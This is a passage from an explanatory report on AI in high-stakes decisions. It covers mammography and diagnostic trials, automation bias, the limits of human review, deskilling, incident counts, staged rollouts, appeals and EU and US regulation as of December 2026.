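AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had one reader instead of two.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, would be no more than 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal but didn't establish that AI reduces these cancers.

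Radiologists with AI found 140 more cancers per 100,000 women, but only 21 fewer cancers came to light later. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so that conclusion is still a judgment.

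MASAI is strong evidence for one way of combining radiologists with software, using one product in one country. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial isn't evidence that the software could replace radiologists.

### Language models that diagnose

Language models have also become good at diagnosing patients, a much more open-ended task than marking a spot on an image. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real cases from the emergency department. In one of these cases, the model correctly identified a patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, as the likely explanation for the symptoms.

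The model was o1-preview, according to Angelo's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (2026). OpenAI released it in September 2024, so current models probably do better. But o1-preview worked from medical records that hospital staff had written after seeing the patients. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them during patient care.

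Microsoft published a larger comparison in October, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Physicians without references got 22% of the hard cases right, so the system's lead depends a good deal on whether doctors can use them.

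*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version worked. One language model played a panel of five doctors, including one who argued against the leading theory and one who objected to expensive tests. Another model had the full case file and revealed a finding only when the panel asked for it. A third compared the final diagnosis with the published one and counted it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

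A simulated patient of this kind answers every question accurately and in clinical language, whereas real patients forget things, misunderstand questions or arrive unconscious. When the panel ordered a test that wasn't in the file, the model with the file made up a realistic result that fitted the case, but real test results are sometimes misleading. Physicians reviewed 508 of the model's answers and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

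The journal's cases also all involve illnesses interesting enough to publish, so they can't show how often the system would wrongly suspect a rare disease in ordinary patients. The emergency cases make the comparison more realistic, but the simulation doesn't cover treatment or whether patients recover, and the physicians worked without specialist colleagues. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess but hasn't given a start date.

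### Good advice that people don't use

Doctors may not improve much when they can consult a model that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Half used conventional resources, and the other half could also use GPT-4, an older model. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

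The physicians therefore left most of the model's advantage unused. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test these explanations. Sánchez offers another untested explanation, that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it.

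Judges have also made limited use of algorithms. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, argue that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. In a separate study, Stevenson found that the law led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also increased. These results fell far short of the large gains in the New York simulation, which assumed that judges would follow the model's recommendations.

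In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but without detectably improving public safety or reducing incarceration. The judges departed from the recommendations systematically. An earlier version of the paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reported that judges were lenient toward young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk largely because of their age.

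Many judges think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. A prediction of reoffending doesn't account for blame, so this leniency would look like a mistake to a researcher who cares only about reoffending. The same problem weakens the case against the New York judges, since some of what looked like bad prediction may have been concern about something else, such as a defendant losing a job. When a judge overrides a score, either may be wrong, or the judge may be considering something the score doesn't measure.

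### Bad advice that people follow

A human reviewer can waste a system's benefits by ignoring good advice or let its errors through by following bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The clearest measurement of this bias in Sánchez's review comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

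| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect the share of machine errors that the reviewer caught. Even very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half. The figures don't apply directly to hospitals, because the readings had no consequences for patients and real systems make far fewer errors. When errors are rarer, radiologists might have better reason to trust the software but less practice at noticing its mistakes.

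People can also rely too much on software when it flags nothing. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is relevant wherever people look mainly at what software flags.

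Two other experiments in the review suggest this is hard to avoid. In one, the same wrong advice hurt physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so relying on a senior colleague instead of a machine may not help. In the other, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI still reasoned worse when a language model gave them advice with planted errors. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the damage.

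### How many errors can a reviewer catch?

Even a reviewer willing to disagree with the system needs time to check each case. Suppose the system decides 100,000 cases and gets 2,000 of them (2%) wrong. Suppose also that a proper check takes five minutes and catches 80% of the errors in the cases checked. A reviewer with less than five minutes per case checks as many as possible and approves the rest unread.

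| Cases per reviewer per hour | Seconds per case | Cases properly checked | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 300 | 100% | 80% | 400 |
| 60 | 60 | 20% | 16% | 1,680 |
| 600 | 6 | 2% | 1.6% | 1,968 |
| 3,000 | 1.2 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1,994 |

The bottom row matches the pace that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors. In all four rows, an organization could truthfully say that a person approved every decision.

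Checking every case properly would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time reviewers for a year. At 100 million cases, it would take about 5,000 reviewers. Software can take on more cases at little extra cost, but a reviewer needs another five minutes to check each one. Unless the organization keeps hiring reviewers, it moves down the table as it grows, and a larger share of the system's errors reaches people.

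Choosing which cases to check helps a lot. In the test of a small language model on 1,218 questions, the least confident fifth of its answers contained about 72% of its errors. If errors here followed the same pattern, a reviewer with 60 cases an hour who checked the least confident fifth would catch about 58% of the errors instead of 16%. The Swedish trial similarly used its software to send the riskiest mammograms to a second radiologist. The drawback is that nobody checks the errors the system is confident about.

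Reviewers can also reverse decisions that were right. In the top row they correct 1,600 errors, but if they wrongly reverse 2% of the 98,000 correct decisions, they introduce 1,960 new ones, and review increases the total number of errors. Review reduces total errors only if reviewers wrongly reverse less than about 1.6% of correct decisions. This limit falls as the system becomes more accurate.

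The table assumes that reviewers are equally alert all day. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms from 400 women a week, eight women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software misses one cancer in ten. The radiologist will see a cancer that the software missed in one of every 1,250 women, or about once every three weeks. Improving the software would make such cases rarer and probably harder to stay alert for.

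In 2022, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its planned oversight works.

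The experiments on automation bias support Green's doubts, but MASAI shows that some arrangements work. These findings are compatible because the Swedish researchers measured how well radiologists and software performed together before recommending the combination. A benefits agency that merely requires an employee to sign each decision has no such evidence.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer also has to be able to do the job without the software, and using the software may weaken that ability. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software clearly helps doctors find them while it is on. Sánchez reports two randomized trials in which it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

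Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors at four Polish centers found adenomas without the software, before and after the centers introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop wasn't due to beginners failing to learn.

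The study wasn't randomized, and critics have suggested other explanations, such as fewer adenomas among patients in the second period or seasonal effects. The doctors were also busier, because the centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI. A loss of skill within three months would be surprisingly fast, and the study can't show whether it would last. The findings justify running a randomized trial before deciding whether to remove the software.

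Even if the whole drop was real, patients could still gain overall. Suppose that, compared with before a clinic adopted the software, detection is nine percentage points higher when the software is on and six points lower when it is off. The clinic then finds more adenomas overall if it uses the software in more than 40% of procedures. The loss would matter most during an outage, or when a doctor moves to a hospital without the software. Doctors could also become worse at spotting what the software misses, which would reduce the gain even when it is on.

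### What incident counts can show

Public debate about whether AI is becoming more harmful often relies on incident databases. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual report, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell consider these figures severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to report their failures.

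The count of reported incidents more than doubled in two years, but we can't calculate an error rate from it because nobody knows how many decisions AI systems made. Reported incidents per decision fell by about three quarters if the number of decisions grew tenfold over the same period, but rose by about a fifth if it only doubled. The share of incidents that people report may also have changed. Journalists look for AI stories more than they used to, and a chatbot error that nobody would have written about in 2019 can now make the news.

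The total also depends on who counts the incidents and how. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases and identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Two databases whose staff select the entries supplied 2,872, and a third that groups news reports automatically supplied the other 6,129. The databases define an incident differently, and the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) drew 9,705 entries from the same three databases and used one media article for each.

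Incidents also vary in how much harm they represent. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode and any lawsuits that follow as a single incident. By that rule, the Dutch childcare scandal, with about 40,000 recognized victims, would be one incident, and so would a chatbot's false answer to one customer. Some entries may involve no added harm. The AI Incident Database's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) entry lists Virginia's risk scores as an incident because they failed to lower incarceration, but that doesn't mean they made judges' decisions worse.

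Incident reports still show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened. A police department can learn from wrongful arrests that a lineup may repeat a face search's mistake, even without knowing how often this occurs. But incident databases don't record the mistakes people would have made without the software, or the harm it prevented. For example, they might include a woman whose cancer was missed by AI-supported screening, but they won't include the 140 additional cancers it finds per 100,000 women.

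## What measures limit the harm as automation spreads?

An institution can limit the harm from an automated decision at several points, starting before it buys any software.

### Whether to automate at all

Wang and colleagues make the best-known case against automating. They object to "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing decisions about that person on the prediction. This definition includes COMPAS but excludes Robodebt, which didn't use machine learning, and software that sends patrols to districts, which doesn't make decisions about individuals.

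They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight consequential ones for seven flaws.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student who seems likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so tutoring won't help |
| The target differs from the goal | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| New cases differ from the training data | Courts across the US use a score fitted to a small sample of defendants in Ohio |
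| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, but a formula with two did nearly as well |
| No technical fix removes unequal errors between groups | Groups with different base rates can't have equal error rates of every kind |
| People can't contest the decision | Defendants can't correct errors in the criminal history that COMPAS uses |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney-transplant score would have favored patients whose kidneys failed young, which weakened the reason to look after them |

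Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws, whereas now outside groups have to show that it does harm. They would demand more where the stakes are high, where people have no other institution to turn to, and where the decision imposes a burden such as jail. In their 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the published version, they drop that phrase and argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

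Wang and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They chose the eight systems for their importance and drew some of their evidence from similar products or their own reasoning. Finding a flaw also doesn't show how much harm it causes, or whether the caseworker the software replaces would do better. Their claim about the burden of proof is more persuasive, because the developer usually has the data and the defendant doesn't.

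Some economists are much more optimistic. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. Their measure divides the benefit to people by the net cost to the government, and counts as infinite when a program pays for itself. All of the algorithms scored infinity, but this doesn't show that the benefits were large, since a program that saved the government one dollar and helped one person would score the same. Ludwig and colleagues recommend more funding to develop and carefully evaluate these programs, rather than expanding them straight away.

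The critics now want something close to this. All four worked on the paper by Liu and colleagues, which proposes judging a prediction together with the action that follows it. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system found weak or no effects. Both programs tried to identify students in trouble, so knowing a program's accuracy isn't enough to predict which kind will help. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who pays for the evidence and whether a system may run before that evidence exists.

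An agency can sometimes do more good by helping more people than by paying for a predictive model. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) examines when better prediction is worth more than helping additional people. For example, an agency with €1 million can help 1,000 people at €1,000 each. If half the people picked by a simple rule need the help, the agency reaches 500 people in need. A model that costs €200,000 leaves money for only 800 people, so it has to be right 62.5% of the time to do as well. With a budget of €10 million, the same model has to be right only about 51% of the time, because its fixed cost is spread over more people.

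Another option is to choose neighborhoods or schools instead of individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals works better only when the budget is high and inequality between the groups is low.

### Checking the target

If the institution decides to go ahead, it should address the problem of proxies by comparing the system's target with what the institution wants to achieve. The best evidence for this measure is the hospital software whose racial bias mostly disappeared in tests when the manufacturer changed the target.

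The hard part is measuring the goal directly. The lender that predicts late payments would have to follow a few hundred loans to the end, and an employer would have to measure how well people do their jobs. Narayanan knows of no vendor of hiring software that has let independent auditors test whether its scores predict performance, although bias audits have become standard in the industry. Journalists who tested Retorio, which scores video interviews, found that adding a bookshelf or glasses to the same video raised the score a lot. A bias audit could miss the effect of a bookshelf if bookshelves are equally common in every group.

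The risk score above which a court detains people needs a similar check. Narayanan describes a survey by Stevenson and Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that detention before trial is justified only by an extremely high risk of serious crime, higher than any existing score can identify. Hypothetical choices are a rough guide, but a court that sets a threshold is already trading the harm of crime against the harm of jail.

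### Testing at each site

Validating a model at each site addresses distribution shift. This is necessary because a model may need different thresholds in different places, as the sepsis model did across health systems. The number of records required depends on how rare the predicted outcome is. To measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within five percentage points, a site needs about 246 true cases. That takes about 2,460 records if the base rate is 10%, but 12,300 if it is 2%. A small county court may never have that many records. It can pool its records with similar courts, accept a less precise estimate or not use the score.

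The next step is silent running, in which the software scores live cases but staff decide without seeing the results. This can reveal missing data, late scores or more alarms than staff can handle before anyone relies on the software. It can also show how some cases the software would have rejected turn out, which is usually unknown. Suppose the lender's staff approve 9,000 of 10,000 applications, and the software would have rejected 500 of those 9,000. If 450 of the 500 repay, the software would have turned away 450 good customers. The lender still doesn't learn whether the 1,000 applicants its staff rejected would have repaid. Silent running also means paying for the software while staff do all the work, and it can't show how staff will react to the scores or whether decisions will start a feedback loop.

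### How large should the first stage be?

A staged rollout limits how many people a flaw can reach before someone finds it. Consider an agency that decides a million claims a year. Under its staff, 2% of decisions are wrongful denials, and it wants to notice if a new system raises this to 3%. It assigns claims at random to the system or to staff, and has experts check the denials in both groups. The number of claims needed in each group is

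n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0.03 and p is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The comparison needs about 3,800 claims in each group. If a tenth of claims end in denial, the experts have to check about 760 files across both groups.

Suppose the experts take 90 days to finish after the last of these claims, and the system keeps deciding claims in the meantime.

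| Share of claims the system decides | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to reach 3,800 claims | 139 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Days until the result is known | 229 | 104 | 91 |
| Wrongful denials by the system, at 3% | 190 | 850 | 7,500 |
| Of these, more than staff would have made | 63 | 285 | 2,500 |

Starting the system at 1% of claims instead of 100% prevents about 2,400 extra wrongful denials. At full coverage, the system decides enough claims to test it by the second day, so most of the harm occurs during the 90-day wait for the result. If the agency handed claims back to its staff after the first 3,800 and waited for the result, the system would cause about 38 extra wrongful denials at any coverage. At 100%, the agency also has no staff group for comparison and must use earlier years, when the claims may have been different.

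Expanding coverage slowly also causes harm if the system makes fewer mistakes than the process it replaces. If it would have cut wrongful denials from 2% to 1%, waiting 229 days at 1% coverage would allow about 6,200 wrongful denials that the system would have prevented. At 10% coverage, the figure is about 2,600. An agency with good results from silent running could therefore reasonably start at 10%. Faster checking would reduce both the harm from delay and the harm from undetected errors.

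The agency should write its stopping rule before it starts, including which error rate it will measure, when it will check the results and who can switch the system off. If it checks five times and stops whenever a result is significant at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%, so each check needs a stricter threshold. An average can also hide harm to a minority. To detect the same rise in a group that makes up a tenth of claimants, the system would have to decide about 38,000 claims. Amsterdam stopped in time when it ended Smart Check after the pilot.

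### Monitoring after the rollout

A system that passes these tests can still fail when its cases change. Counting decisions gives the quickest warning. If the agency normally denies 8% of about 2,740 claims a day, it expects 219 denials, with a standard deviation of 14. A rise to 10% would mean 274 denials, which is unlikely to happen by chance on a single day. But the count can't show whether the new denials are wrong, as the sepsis alerts during COVID-19 illustrated. To find that out, the agency needs experts to check a random sample of denials every month. It also needs somebody with the authority to act on what they find, since Robodebt continued for years after its flaw was public.

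### Appeals that pause the decision

Appeals correct individual errors, and those that pause the decision also reduce the harm while the person waits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could cut off welfare payments, since the recipient might have nothing else to live on.

Suppose an agency stops payments of €1,000 a month to 1,000 people, 300 of them wrongly, and appeals take four months. If all 300 appeal and receive nothing in the meantime, they go without €1.2 million that they are owed. If payments continue during appeals and 200 of the other 700 people also appeal, the agency pays out €800,000 that it doesn't owe and may not recover. Hearing appeals in one month would cut either amount by three quarters. Continuing payments during appeals doesn't help new applicants, who have no payment to continue, or people who never appeal. An agency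 that loses an appeal because of a software fault should therefore look for everyone else affected by the fault.

None of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues examined seemed to offer adequate ways to contest a decision. They say this is partly because explaining decisions and hearing appeals takes staff time, which automation was supposed to save. Narayanan adds that vendors often advertise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

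### Measures against shared failure

Several institutions can pass all these tests and still fail together if they rely on the same vendor. Using more than one vendor makes the worst failure less likely. Suppose any vendor has a 10% chance each year of releasing a bad update, which would wrong 10,000 people if that vendor served everyone. Splitting the work between two independent vendors leaves the average at 1,000 people a year, but lowers the chance of wronging all 10,000 from 10% to 1%. The chance of at least one bad update rises to 19%, and the institution has two systems to test. The benefit shrinks if the vendors share data, targets or an underlying language model.

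Randomization helps people who would otherwise land just below the same cutoff everywhere. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) tested this on Swiss unemployment data, where a model chose a quarter of people for assistance. For 1,000 people and 250 places, one version gives the 125 highest-ranked people a place and draws lots for the other 125 places among the 250 people nearest the cutoff. This lowered the measured benefit by only 0.8%, because a model can barely distinguish people so close together. The lottery also lets the agency compare winners with losers to find out whether the assistance works. People far below the cutoff still have no chance, so the lottery doesn't help anyone the model wrongly ranks that low.

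Outside researchers who are given access to automated systems can find flaws that every customer shares and none has reason to look for, such as the bias in the hospital software. This access puts privacy at risk and makes it harder for vendors to keep their systems secret, but secure research facilities can reduce both problems.

### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An institution may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

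In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this to shared suppliers in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had produced a score and a bank had refused a loan, so each could say that it hadn't made an automated decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, which has to be judged case by case.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception more easily. Member states agreed on their position on the wider package on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come.

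The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the system before it makes a decision. The main duties for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. These correspond to many of the measures above, but they don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, they now apply from August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay is that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk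 systems has appeared.

The US has no general federal equivalent. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, delayed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that starts on January 1, 2027. The new law centers on notice, correction of wrong data and human review after an adverse decision. By the same date, businesses must comply with the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and healthcare. The rules require businesses to give notice and explanations, and generally to let people opt out or appeal to a human. A person's involvement counts only if that person knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision, so approving a file every 1.2 seconds would be hard to defend as human involvement.

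Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed physician or other qualified professional, not software, make any health insurance denial based on medical necessity. Any software used must take account of the patient's own clinical history. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed similar limits. State insurance laws don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, so they don't protect most Americans with coverage through work. The laws also rarely specify how long the professional must spend on a file.

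### What enforcement has shown

Courts and regulators can discount human review that is only nominal and act against inadequate testing, but in two cases from 2023 they did so only after the harm had occurred. An Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss several drivers was little more than symbolic. The US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, alleging that the company had deployed the software in hundreds of stores without checking its accuracy and had wrongly flagged thousands of customers.

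Requirements to test systems in advance have been harder to enforce. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only software that largely replaces human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs does. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible problems.

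The AI Act could have similar difficulties. National authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report (2026) points out that enforcement can start only once each country has set up its authority. Incident records also don't show which responses work. Popchanovska and colleagues classified what organizations reportedly did after thousands of AI incidents, from lawsuits to public denials, but didn't measure whether harm fell afterwards.

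### Do these duties slow useful systems?

The rollout example shows that delaying a system can hurt more people than its flaws would. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the recent amendment mostly delayed the requirements without fixing this. Companies will have another 16 months before the duties for stand-alone systems apply, but the duties will be much the same. People wronged by a faulty system during those months will have less protection.

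Narayanan thinks regulators should measure the cost of compliance, but warns that costs are often easier to count than benefits, which can bias the comparison against regulation. Much of the cost is fixed. A €200,000 validation study adds €200 per person for a system that makes decisions about 1,000 people, but 20 cents per person for one that makes decisions about a million. The objection that compliance costs too much is therefore strongest for small systems with low stakes, and much weaker for a system that covers a whole country.
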